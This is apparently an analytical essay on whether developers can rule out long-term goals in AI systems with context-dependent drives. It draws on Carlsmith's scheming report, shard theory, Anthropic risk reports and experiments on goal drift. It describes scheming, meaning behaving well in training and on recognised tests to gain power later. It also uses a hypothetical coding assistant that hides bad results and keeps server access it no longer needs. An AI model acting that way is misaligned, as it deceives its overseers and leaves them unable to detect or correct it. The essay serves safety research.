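# Ruling out long-term goals in AI systems whose motivations depend on context

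## Episodes, long-term goals and drives that depend on context

A goal-class exclusion is a safety claim that an AI system has no goals of a specific dangerous kind. For instance, a developer might claim that a model has no goals about the distant future, and so no reason to gather influence now for use later. This is narrower than claiming that the model's goals are good, because it rules out only one kind of goal.

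Such claims are needed because of the way developers build AI systems. A large neural network consists of billions of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them in small steps so that the network's outputs score better on some measure. Nobody writes a goal into the weights, so developers have to infer whatever goals the finished system has, and its behaviour in training is a poor guide to them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that systems that behave the same way in training can have radically different outcomes once in use, depending on what motivated the behaviour. An assistant may give honest answers because it values honesty or because good conduct now will bring it wider access later, and the transcripts would look alike in both cases.

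To prove that a system's goals are good, a developer would have to decide what good goals are for every situation the system might meet, and then show that the network has them. Ruling out long-term goals requires less. A model that cares only about its current task may cheat at that task or flatter the person who set it, so its goals aren't good, but it has no motive to prepare now to gain power next year. A system that already deceives its examiners will also work against any test for deception, so it may be easier to test for something simpler that long-term deception requires, before the deception begins.

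Developers do make claims of this form. In 2025 Anthropic said it was moderately confident that its model Claude Opus 4 "does not have consistent, coherent dangerous goals". A heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment", where misalignment means motivation at odds with what the developer intended. That wording allows for a model that has no single dangerous goal across everything it does but still has bad motives in some situations. It is much less clear whether developers can rule out long-term goals in such a model than in one with a single fixed aim.

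### What counts as an episode

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a long study written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines long-term goals relative to the incentivized episode, the stretch of time over which training directly rewards or penalizes a model for the results of its actions. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, the training process scores the results, and an algorithm computes a gradient, which is the small change to each weight that makes high-scoring actions more likely. Results that arrive too late to affect the gradient fall outside the episode. If a training run began on 1 January 2023 and ended on 1 July, its incentivized episode could have been much shorter than six months but no longer, because results after 1 July could not have changed the weights.

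Carlsmith separates this from the intuitive episode, which is whatever natural-looking unit the developers call an episode, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. Training sometimes pressures the model to consider what happens after that unit ends, even when developers give the reward at the end of it and then reset the environment.

In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. Taking the point always leaves today's agent 1 point better off. It ends the day with 11 points instead of 10 if yesterday's agent gave, and with 1 instead of 0 if yesterday's agent took. Yet in the long run, an agent that gives every day collects 10 points a day, while an agent that takes every day collects 1. The question is which of these habits training produces.

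The answer depends on the algorithm. Carlsmith reports experiments from 2020 in which Krueger and colleagues trained simple agents with two methods. Agents trained with policy gradients, which here compare actions by the reward they bring within the day, learned to take. Some agents trained with Q-learning learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored the reward of future days. This is probably because Q-learning keeps an average of the reward that has come with each action. An agent that usually gives is usually acting on the day after a gift, when rewards are higher, so giving builds up a high average. Although the developers had called a day an episode, training these agents favoured behaviour that increased reward on later days.

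Selection on top of ordinary training can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps only the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that can sacrifice early games to do better in the last one then has an advantage, however the developer defines an episode. Training also pushes language models to do some of the work for later words while predicting the next one, so treating each word as an episode would underestimate how far ahead they look.

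Before anyone can claim that a system has no goals beyond the episode, they have to work out how long the episode is from the details of the training process, and preferably from experiments too. Carlsmith admits that the concept of an episode is hard to define precisely and hard to measure. One reader replied to Carlsmith that the concept is confused and that some of the conclusions drawn from it are invalid. The definition does give awkward results in some cases. Suppose human raters want a model to maximize a company's long-term profit, and they reward it today for actions they predict will bring that profit. Carlsmith counts only consequences that have actually happened by the time the weights change, so long-term profit falls outside the episode, even though training clearly pushes the model towards it.

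### Goals beyond the episode, and scheming

A beyond-episode goal is a concern for outcomes that fall after the incentivized episode ends. Training can produce such a goal without any direct pressure towards it. Suppose a model earns reward for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. "Collect coins for the next ten minutes" and "collect coins for all time" may earn it the same reward, in which case nothing that happens after the tenth minute can affect which goal training favours. Which one the model acquires then depends on other factors, such as which a network can represent more simply. Carlsmith loosely compares this to human evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years and cannot have selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about that future.

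Many goals of this kind would be harmless in themselves. For example, a model might care whether a bridge it helped to design is still standing in fifty years. The main danger is that a long-term goal can motivate scheming, which is performing well in training in order to gain power later and use it to advance a beyond-episode goal. Carlsmith lists three things a model needs in order to scheme. It must have situational awareness, which includes understanding that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must have a beyond-episode goal. And it must judge that earning reward now is a good way for it, or for other AI systems, to gain power that will advance that goal. The long-term goal is necessary because a model that doesn't care what happens next year has no reason to seek power it would only have then.

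In 2023, Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of scheming in a model that was somewhat better than humans, coherently goal-directed and situationally aware, and that developers had trained with the standard methods of the time on varied, long real-world tasks. He describes this as a gut estimate. The number of different goals that could lead to scheming raises the estimate. For example, a model that wanted paperclips for all time and a model that wanted happiness for all time would both have reason to score well in training and wait.

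A schemer also has reason to behave well on any test it recognises as one. A model that wants only reward within the episode lacks that reason, and developers can use this difference to tell the two apart. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that seeks only reward takes the offer, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A schemer that cares about reaching deployment has reason to refuse.

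This is why someone might prefer to exclude beyond-episode goals as a class instead of looking for schemers one by one. If the exclusion held, it would rule out scheming whatever the long-term goal was. Other dangers would remain, because a model with no goals beyond the episode can still fake good behaviour to get its reward. Carlsmith thinks it might even try to seize control for the same purpose, especially if the episode is long.

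### Drives that belong to situations

Ruling out long-term goals is easy to define for a system with one stable objective, because it only requires that the objective not extend past the end of the episode. Carlsmith assumes that the models he discusses make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, though he expects the machinery behind the plans to be messy. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays, starts from a different picture and offers a theory of how learning by reward creates values in people and perhaps in machines. Introducing an interview with Quintin Pope, the podcast AXRP contrasted "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires", the second of which is what shard theory describes.

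Shard theory starts with human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from CHAI, the research centre where Alex Turner then worked, describes them as "contextually activated influences on decision-making". The theory calls each such influence a shard.

A man has a drink at the end of a bad day and feels better. The relief is a reward, and his brain responds by crudely strengthening the mental processes that led to it. *Shard Theory: An Overview* suggests, as a plausible rule, that the brain strengthens everything that was running in the last thirty seconds but not just before that. For this man, that might include noticing the sign over the bar, turning in at the door and catching the barman's eye, along with a few irrelevant twitches that later experience will not reinforce.

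The strengthened processes run only when the circumstances that preceded the reward recur, such as the sign, the street, or the end of another bad day. Each time they lead to another drink, they grow stronger and become linked to whatever tends to trigger them, so leaving work by the side door becomes part of the same habit. After some years, the man has a large cluster of linked processes, called a shard, that steers his behaviour in some contexts but not in others.

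He has other shards, which formed in the same way around his family, his work and his health. When several are active, each makes some actions more likely and others less likely, and their combined strength determines what he does. Proponents of the theory compare this to bidding. The simplest shards are little more than reflexes, but large ones can involve foresight, which *Shard Theory: An Overview* uses to explain why some people swing between drinking heavily and carefully avoiding bars. While no alcohol is in sight, the man's concern for his family and his health determines what he does, including which streets he walks down. When a colleague puts a glass in front of him one evening, the drinking shard becomes active and outweighs the others. Someone who knew him only from morning meetings would have seen no sign of that shard.

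Extending the argument from people to AI depends on the two learning in similar ways. Pope argued on AXRP that people learn mostly through prediction and reward, much as language models do in training. If so, reward in training should strengthen whichever of the network's computations led to high-scoring output, and those computations should remain specific to the kinds of input on which they were strengthened.

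Shard theory is a conjecture, as its own advocates said early on. *Shard Theory: An Overview* rates the attempt as "probably not going to pan out" and concedes that the theory has no good explanation of why people get better with age at learning from old mistakes. But goal-class exclusions rely on a weaker idea that is still in use, which is that an AI's decisions are the product of many patterns that particular contexts can activate and that training can strengthen. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also treats decisions this way. It refers to motivations only to predict what a system will do, and does not claim that the network contains a separate part for each one. Experiments are needed to test how well real models fit even this weaker idea.

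In this weaker sense, a drive is a learned influence on behaviour that is active only in some contexts. Its trigger is whatever feature of the input activates it, whether or not anyone put that feature there on purpose.

### A coding assistant

Suppose developers train an AI system to write software, one programming task at a time. As in a simplified case from *The behavioral selection model*, its reward is the number of automatic tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that stands in for human judgement. The reward model gives high scores to answers that users like and low scores to answers that break the developers' rules, for instance by changing files without permission. Suppose also that someone has done the analysis Carlsmith asks for and confirmed that the incentivized episode ends when the task ends.

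After training, the assistant has drives to pass the tests, please the user and follow the rules. These drives sometimes conflict. A user may ask for a shortcut that the rules forbid, or the quickest way to pass a test may be to write code that the user would hate. However such conflicts are resolved, none of these drives concerns anything that happens after the task ends. If the assistant has no other drives, it has no beyond-episode goals.

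The assistant might also have a drive to secure a project's long-term success that is active only when it is running a large project alone. The trigger might be a combination of wide permissions, weeks of accumulated work and no human in the conversation. The assistant would then care whether the project will be thriving in a year, well beyond the end of any episode it met in training. Many of the effects may be welcome, such as cleaner code and better documentation than anyone asked for. But the drive could also lead the assistant to withhold a bad result that might get the project cancelled, or to keep access to a server it no longer needs.

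This project drive plays no part in other situations. *The behavioral selection model* distinguishes a motivation that is always present but rarely has anything to act on from one that is present only in some contexts. A model that always cares about passing faulty tests but rarely meets one has the first kind of motivation, while the project drive is the second kind. When the assistant is fixing a single bug, it is indifferent to where the project will be in a year. It could truthfully say so if a user asked, because it has no plan to conceal on that input.

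How rare the drive is also depends on which inputs are counted. Its activation frequency is the share of inputs, in a stated distribution, on which it affects what the system does. Suppose the drive activates only in large projects that the assistant runs alone, and these make up one session in 10,000. Its frequency is then at most 0.01% across all sessions, but could be 100% across those projects. A developer who samples everyday sessions might never encounter the drive, while a company that hands the same model its whole codebase might encounter it every time.

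The claim that this assistant has no beyond-episode goals raises three questions. First, does the claim have a definite meaning when the assistant has such a goal on some inputs but lacks it on nearly all others? Second, if it does, is one drive that is active in a few sessions out of many thousands enough to make the claim false, or to defeat the safety argument that rests on it? Third, could anyone find the drive when it is inactive in almost every session they might examine?

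## What the exclusion says about a system with many drives

Whether the claim "this model has no long-term goals" has a definite meaning depends partly on how a network holds its goals. One possibility Carlsmith describes is clean goal-directedness, in which a "goal slot" holds the goal and a separate "goal-pursuing engine" contains everything that serves it, including the system's knowledge of the world, its skills and its ability to work out how to reach an end. Training could change the goal in the slot without changing the engine, and the same abilities would then serve a different objective. To rule out long-term goals in such a system, an examiner would only have to find the slot and read it.

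A system with messy goal-directedness has no separate slot for its goals. What looks like the pursuit of a goal comes from a "tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics, impulses, desires, and so on", and it is hard to tell final goals from intermediate ones, or goals from skills and beliefs. People are partly like this. Someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar and find themselves reaching for one. A bond trader may do better with learned rules of thumb than by reasoning through every trade, even though the same rules would fail with cryptocurrency. Such rules tend to work better when speed matters and the range of tasks is narrow, while explicit planning tends to work better when tasks vary. Carlsmith thinks AI systems around human level, and even somewhat above it, will plausibly stay messy to some extent. He treats the distinction between messy and clean goal-directedness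 as a spectrum and says he isn't fully clear on it.

Messiness matters for scheming because what a messy system wants affects what it can do. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about the animals or the money, but loves doing every farm task as efficiently as possible. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob is less rough with the animals and his horror keeps distracting him. A scheming AI is like Bob, since it does its training tasks for the sake of something else. If its values and abilities are as mixed as Bob's, it may score worse than a model that simply likes the work, and training would then tend to select against it. But spies can do well in governments they despise, so the example leaves open how well a schemer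 would perform.

Scheming may also require a cleaner kind of agency than ordinary good behaviour does. A chatbot can earn much of its reward through local habits, without an overall plan. A schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will bring it power, and it has to be ready to stop when the time comes, so its planning must control its habits. Carlsmith gives the extreme example of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft. It adapts flexibly within the game but is brittle in other ways, and it would have to become much more goal-directed than winning requires before it could scheme.

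This argument counts against a model whose good behaviour is strategic in every context. It is less reassuring about the coding assistant with a rare project drive. That assistant behaves well on ordinary tasks because its other drives favour it, and it needs to plan for next year only on the few projects where the rare drive is active. Messy motivations also don't prevent a system from seeking power, just as they don't prevent people from doing so.

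### A model with weighted drives

A simple model makes it easier to say what the exclusion could mean for such a system. It is only an illustration, and real networks may not work this way. Suppose that in context x the assistant takes whichever action a has the highest total score:

S(a, x) = w₁(x)·u₁(a, x) + w₂(x)·u₂(a, x) + … + wₙ(x)·uₙ(a, x)

Here uᵢ(a, x) is how strongly drive i favours action a in context x, and wᵢ(x) is the drive's weight in that context, which is zero when its trigger is absent. The network's own weights determine these drive weights but are distinct from them. A perfectly clean system is the special case with a single drive that has the same weight in every context.

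A drive is long-term if its choices depend on outcomes after the episode ends. Suppose two situations differ only in what the assistant has reason to expect will happen after the episode. In the first, it has reason to expect that keeping a server login will help the project next year, and in the second, that the login will be useless. A drive to pass the tests ranks the available actions the same way in both. A drive to help the project favours keeping the login only in the first, so it is long-term.

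A drive can also be present in the sum without changing the outcome. Suppose the drive to follow the rules has weight 3 and favours giving up the login by one point, while the project drive has weight 2 and favours keeping it by one point. The assistant gives up the login. On another project, nobody has written a rule about access, so the rule-following drive's weight falls to 1 and the assistant keeps the login. The project drive has the same weight in both cases but changes the outcome only in the second. A long-term drive that other drives always outweigh never affects behaviour, so its activation frequency is zero. It could still take effect if one of those other drives weakened.

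### Four readings of the exclusion

In terms of this model, a developer who says that the assistant has no long-term goals could mean at least four things.

The weakest reading is that no long-term drive governs most of the assistant's behaviour. This majority reading is true of an assistant with a project drive that is active in one session out of 10,000, and it would still be true if the drive were active in 40% of sessions. It rules out a model that does nearly everything for one distant goal, but not a model with fifty unrelated long-term drives that each govern a different 2% of inputs, even though together those drives would govern everything the model does.

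On the strict reading, no long-term drive has any weight in any context, so wᵢ(x) = 0 for every long-term drive i and every x. A single session in which the project drive is active makes this false. Of the four readings, only this one would rule out scheming in every situation. No amount of sampling can establish it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 1,000 pieces long. To assert it, a developer would need an argument about how the network works or how training shaped it.

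The frequency reading sets a limit, δ, and holds that long-term drives affect behaviour on less than that fraction of deployment inputs:

P(some long-term drive affects behaviour on x) < δ, for x drawn from deployment

If δ is 0.1%, the assistant passes because its long-term drive is active on 0.01% of inputs, but it could fail at a company that uses it only to run large projects unattended. The claim therefore depends on how the model is used as well as on the model itself, and it can become false without any retraining. If unattended projects grew from one session in 10,000 to one in 100, the drive's frequency could reach 1%, ten times the limit. The formula counts every input on which some long-term drive is active, so a model with twenty such drives, each active on a separate 0.01% of inputs, fails at 0.2% even though each drive would pass alone.

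Finally, the developer could mean that the expected harm from long-term drives is below some limit. Suppose people run a million sessions a day, so that the project drive is active in 100 of them. If it leads the assistant to hide a bad result in one in 50 of those sessions, and each hidden result costs somebody $50,000, the expected harm is $100,000 a day. The assistant would fail a limit of $10,000 a day, even though it passed the frequency test. A drive that only made the assistant write better documentation could be active in 30% of sessions and cause no harm.

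| Reading | Rare drive that hides bad results (0.01% of sessions) | Common drive that only improves documentation (30% of sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term drive governs most behaviour | True | True |
| No long-term drive is active in any context | False | False |
| Long-term drives affect under 0.1% of inputs | True | False |
| Expected harm is under $10,000 a day | False | True |

If the strict reading is true, the other three are too. None of the others implies the strict one, and either of the frequency and harm readings can be true while the other is false. The harm reading is closest to what people ultimately care about. But ruling out a class of goals was attractive largely because it avoided judging which goals are good, and estimating harm requires that judgement. Expected harm also depends on things outside the model. If the company hired someone to check every result, expected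 harm would fall without any change in the assistant's drives.

### Where the episode ends

All four readings rely on a boundary between outcomes during the episode and outcomes after it. For a single training environment, Carlsmith places that boundary at the latest outcome that can still affect the gradient. But developers train a model in many environments. One might score a bug fix after ten minutes, and another might score a software project after three days. A drive to have the code work tomorrow is therefore aimed at an outcome after the episode in the first environment but during it in the second.

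There are no training episodes in deployment, so the developer has to choose a time limit. Using the longest episode from training, three days in this example, gives a single fixed limit, but the exclusion then permits concern for outcomes a day away even on ten-minute tasks. Using the episode length from the training environment that most resembles the current input is stricter, but someone has to judge the resemblance. A drive that was within the limit in the environment that produced it would also violate the exclusion if it appeared on a shorter task. A limit in calendar time, such as a week, is the easiest to understand, but it has no direct connection to what training rewarded.

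Caring about reward beyond the current episode isn't always dangerous. The essay *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* considers models that care about reward in later episodes, but only within a short period of calendar time. Such a model would not resist having its motivations changed, because the effects would come too late for it to care about.

Developers can at least check what each training environment encourages. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an evaluation of whether training environments gave a model an incentive to pursue goals that extend broadly into the real world, beyond the immediate task, and whether seeking power, resources or influence would help it earn high reward. No environment scored highly, and a manual review of the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning.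 This is useful evidence about direct incentives, but the evaluation doesn't measure how long each episode was, and it can't rule out a long-term drive that training produced without directly rewarding it.

A time limit on a system's goals also misses goals that concern other episodes running at the same time. Suppose several copies of a model work on the same codebase at once, each scored on its own part. A copy that neglects its part to help another copy is pursuing something outside its own episode, even if all the work is over within the hour. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* counts this as beyond-episode reward-seeking, because the model is maximizing reward for a wider "self", such as every copy with the same weights. One commenter on Carlsmith's account proposed defining an episode as roughly everything through which an agent's actions affect its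 reward, which would limit an episode in space as well as time.

Drives on either side of the boundary may also be closely related. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups a wish for high reward on the current episode with a wish for reinforcement on each single action and a wish to be deployed whatever the reward. Seeking reward within the episode and seeking it beyond the episode share most of their structure, so a small change to the network may be enough to turn one into the other. A developer could not guard against this just by extending the boundary a few weeks, because a model that came to regard all its copies as itself could go from caring about one task to caring about every future one.

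### Goals that are almost never active

Even with the boundary fixed, someone could doubt whether the assistant has a long-term goal while it is fixing a single bug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out a relevant distinction that philosophers draw between occurrent and standing desires. An occurrent desire is playing some role in a person's mind at the moment, while a standing desire, which other writers call dispositional, is one the person has even though it is playing no role just then. Ben may want new skates for two or three months before he gets them, and for most of that time his desire is a standing one.

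Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction between occurrent and dispositional attitudes to neural networks. Occurrent attitudes would be in the activations, the temporary values a network computes for a particular input, while dispositional ones would be in the network's weights. He mostly speaks of an AI system's "goals" rather than its desires, since whether it has desires may depend on whether it has a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly has a goal in his looser sense of the word.

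Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a standing desire is just a disposition to produce them. On this view, the assistant has no long-term goal while it fixes the bug, only a tendency to form one in other contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that standing desires help to explain what people notice and feel. For example, Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen because she already wanted to know what tea was available to her. Similarly, something already in the assistant's weights has to explain why weeks of unsupervised work lead it to plan for next year, when the same circumstances would not have that effect on a different model.

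The project drive differs somewhat from Ben's wish for skates. If a friend mentions a sale over dinner, Ben is interested at once. If a user tells the assistant that its bug fix will ruin the project next year, it may go ahead with the same fix, because on that input it is indifferent to next year. On the most widely held theory of desire, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. During the bug fix, the assistant believes that a different fix would protect the project but has no inclination to choose it, so on this theory it lacks the desire to protect the project then, even though it has that desire when it works on large projects.

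One could reply that the assistant has the desire all along and that some contexts suppress it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wants things to go well for a child named Cecilia. This person may be less disposed to act for her when sleepy without wanting her welfare any less. There may be no clear answer as to whether the assistant is like this person or like someone who starts to care only in certain company.

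A theory of mind can also favour one reading of the exclusion over another. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses dispositionalists, who identify desires with patterns of disposition, and interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, for whom having a desire means that one's behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent with that desire. Both camps agree that desires depend on how an agent is disposed to act. But the best overall interpretation of the assistant might leave out a drive that appears in one session out of 10,000, which would favour the majority reading. Anyone who counts each disposition separately would come closer to the strict reading.

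For safety purposes, it is enough to ask about a system's dispositions, whether or not they should be called goals. Developers release weights, and every deployment of those weights includes the project drive. If only goals active at a given moment counted, any model would pass the exclusion whenever nobody was running it. The strict reading concerns what the weights could produce on any input, while the frequency reading concerns how often they produce it in use.

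### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic has published related definitions. The April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* calls misalignment coherent when a "single, broadly consistent misaligned agent" is a good description of the assistant and misaligned computations play a causal role in most of what it does. Such an agent may be careful enough that its behaviour looks fine in many situations. Misalignment is context-dependent when the assistant is better described as a collection of sub-agents, at least one of them misaligned, that emerge under different conditions. The bad behaviour may then appear only on narrow and rare inputs, and elsewhere the assistant is "genuinely safe and aligned". A sub-agent that rarely appears can also be careful and covert.

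Anthropic places misaligned models on a spectrum from fully coherent misalignment to misalignment that appears on a single prompt, and even then with low probability. Its proposed rough measure of coherence is the fraction of the input space that produces computations its staff would consider misaligned if they had perfect tools for reading the network. Anthropic expects more coherent misalignment to be more severe, partly because it is more likely to be active when the model has a good opportunity to cause harm.

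The fraction resembles the frequency reading, but it is a fraction of the "input space", so its size depends on how one weights the inputs. Most possible strings of text are gibberish that no user will ever type. Even among real inputs, the fraction for the coding assistant's project drive would be far higher at a company that runs only large unattended projects than among users as a whole.

The measure also counts misaligned computations, whereas the exclusion concerns long-term ones. If the project drive only improved documentation, it might not count as misaligned, but it would still violate the strict exclusion. A drive to cheat on the current test would count towards the fraction without violating any exclusion of long-term goals. Anthropic adds that even with perfect tools, it might be unclear whether a piece of reasoning is misaligned, because that may depend on complicated effects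 of how the model generalizes. Whether a choice depends on next year's outcomes is at least a narrower question.

Finally, the fraction of computations that are misaligned doesn't indicate whether they share a goal. A model could be misaligned on 80% of inputs for eighty unrelated reasons and score as high as a model with one plan. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report distinguishes coherent from pervasive misalignment. As Zvi (2026) paraphrases it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a model is coherently misaligned if it is directed at some goal or set of preferences that its developers disfavour, and pervasively misaligned if the misalignment occurs over a broad range of inputs. The report, as Zvi quotes it, also defines misalignment as a hidden property of a particular computation that a model carries out in a particular context. This definition suits a system with many drives, since the same model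 can be misaligned in one context and not in another.

Zvi doubts that the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is natural. A drive might activate only when the model is confident it is not being trained or tested, or when it has enough leverage to gain a lot by acting. Such a drive could be active on very few inputs and still be active whenever it mattered.

The August report uses something like the harm reading to estimate overall risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic defines risk as the expected total of unmitigated catastrophic harm from misaligned computations. It then splits the main part of that risk by type of misalignment and, for each type, multiplies its probability, the harm it would be expected to cause, and the share of that harm that would go unmitigated. Zvi accepts this as an accounting identity but doesn't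 know how anyone would sum over individual computations, so the harm reading may be very hard to apply even though it has a definite meaning.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal

I have assumed so far that there is a fact about which drives a system has. Carlsmith describes a sceptic who says only that a model is a tangle of cognition that reliably gets high reward in training. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view, and lists confusion about goal-directedness among the most likely ways thinking about AI alignment could be badly misguided.

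Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticize, among others, a definition from MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimizes for that goal. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese in a maze is directed at cheese, while one that wanders at random is not. The problem arises when the mouse's choices don't affect the outcome. If the maze contains a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, wandering at random reaches the black hole as well as any other behavior would. Whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole then depends on how the researcher sets up the model.

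The objection about detail is more serious for the exclusion. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow still counts as wanting cheese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, if Nora wants tea, there is a fact about whether she wants a cup in the near future or would be satisfied with one someday. But the goals of a neural network may be much less clear than Nora's.

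Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the network doesn't remove the difficulty, because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large models, since the networks were tiny and the classifier was given only raw weights. The result also doesn't extend to behaviour. Running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have distinguished the two groups.

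That suggests the exclusion could still work if we define a drive's time horizon by what affects the choices it produces. We then don't have to specify the goal exactly. We can ask whether the prospect of cheese tomorrow, with everything today held fixed, changes which way the mouse turns now, whether it wants cheddar or any cheese. Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode is similar.

The definition doesn't require separate drives. Let h(x) be the latest time at which a change in expected outcomes would change what the whole system does in context x. If the boundary is T, then saying that long-term drives never influence the system's choices means that h(x) ≤ T for every x. This condition still makes sense for a network that doesn't divide into distinct parts. It is slightly weaker than the strict reading because it misses a long-term drive that has some weight but is always outweighed.

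Rajcic and Søgaard leave room for such a reply, since they are open to treating measures of goal-directedness as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the tools in suitable settings. Here, researchers would need to state what they assume about the system's abilities, because an assistant that can't predict next year's effects will have a short horizon whatever drives it has, and a more capable successor with the same drives may have a longer one. They would also need to decide how large a change in behaviour counts, because a big network might respond very slightly to almost anything in its input.

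An assistant writing a retirement plan will change the plan if it learns something new about the year 2050. It may do so because it cares how the plan turns out, or only because a better plan will please the user today. To find out which, a researcher would have to keep the user's reaction the same and vary only how the plan turns out. If the assistant still chose the plan that would work in 2050, it would have a beyond-episode goal, and most users would want it to have that goal. The strict reading can therefore be false of a well-behaved assistant, and a developer who ruled out only harmful long-term goals would again have to judge which goals are good.

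The definition also leaves out habits that have long-term effects without being aimed at them. Suppose training happened to reward keeping server logins, and the assistant now keeps every login it receives, whatever it expects to happen later. Its horizon is short, so it satisfies the exclusion on all four readings. Over a year of use, it could still collect as much access as an assistant that planned to use that access.

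## How far the motivations of trained models depend on context

The coding assistant's project drive is an invented example, and real models might not work that way. If a trained model had the same goals in every situation, an examiner could learn them from a modest sample of its behaviour. Experiments so far suggest that models' motivations depend partly on context. Small changes in a model's surroundings can change what it pursues, but some tendencies, especially finishing the task at hand, appear in many different settings.

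### Two goals in one small network

The clearest example of context-dependent goals comes from a network far simpler than a language model. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), co-authored by Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a small region at the top right of the maze. Going to the cheese and going to the top right earned nearly the same reward, so nobody could tell from the training mazes which goal the network had learned. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes, but in others it ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner.

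To check whether this was random, the team took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner fork, and tried to predict the network's choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of mazes, while predictions based on the distances were right in 82.4%. The straight-line distance mattered even after the team controlled for path length, although only the path affects how long the trip takes. Cheese that looks close seems to attract the network more, much as a glass on the table attracts the drinker in shard theory's example.

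The team also found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations arranged roughly like a map of the maze. When the researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. Editing one activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a different part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network probably had other cheese-tracking parts that the team hadn't found.

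These results don't settle whether either drive is ever switched off. The network might have two drives whose weights change with the maze, or it might always be attracted to both targets, with each attraction fading over distance. In either case, nobody could have detected the pull towards the corner from the network's behaviour until the cheese was moved out of the corner.

### Goals that come from the surroundings

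A language model takes many of its goals from the text it is given, so changing the text can change the goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) asked models to manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, told it to maximize profit, while news and stakeholder messages pressed it to reduce emissions instead. The researchers scored drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that served the assigned goal) to 1 (all of it in stocks that served the other goal). Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at about 0.

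The researchers then gave the other models a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, now drifted further. Models that reason before acting mostly resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the profit goal. In another version, the instructions called for 32 steps of cutting emissions before a return to profit, and the transcript showed GPT-4o-mini failing to switch back properly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held.

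Qwen3-235B didn't drift in the first experiment, but it did when given another model's transcript, so someone who ran only the first experiment would have missed the effect. Both goals were already in the text, so the study shows how easily a model can swap one supplied goal for another, but not that the model had a goal of its own stored in its weights. The researchers also found a different pattern in a simulated emergency room, and they tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

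Objects can also attract a model when they are useless for its task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. In other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, one of them with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when the key was present and 75.5% when it was absent, but with about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance.

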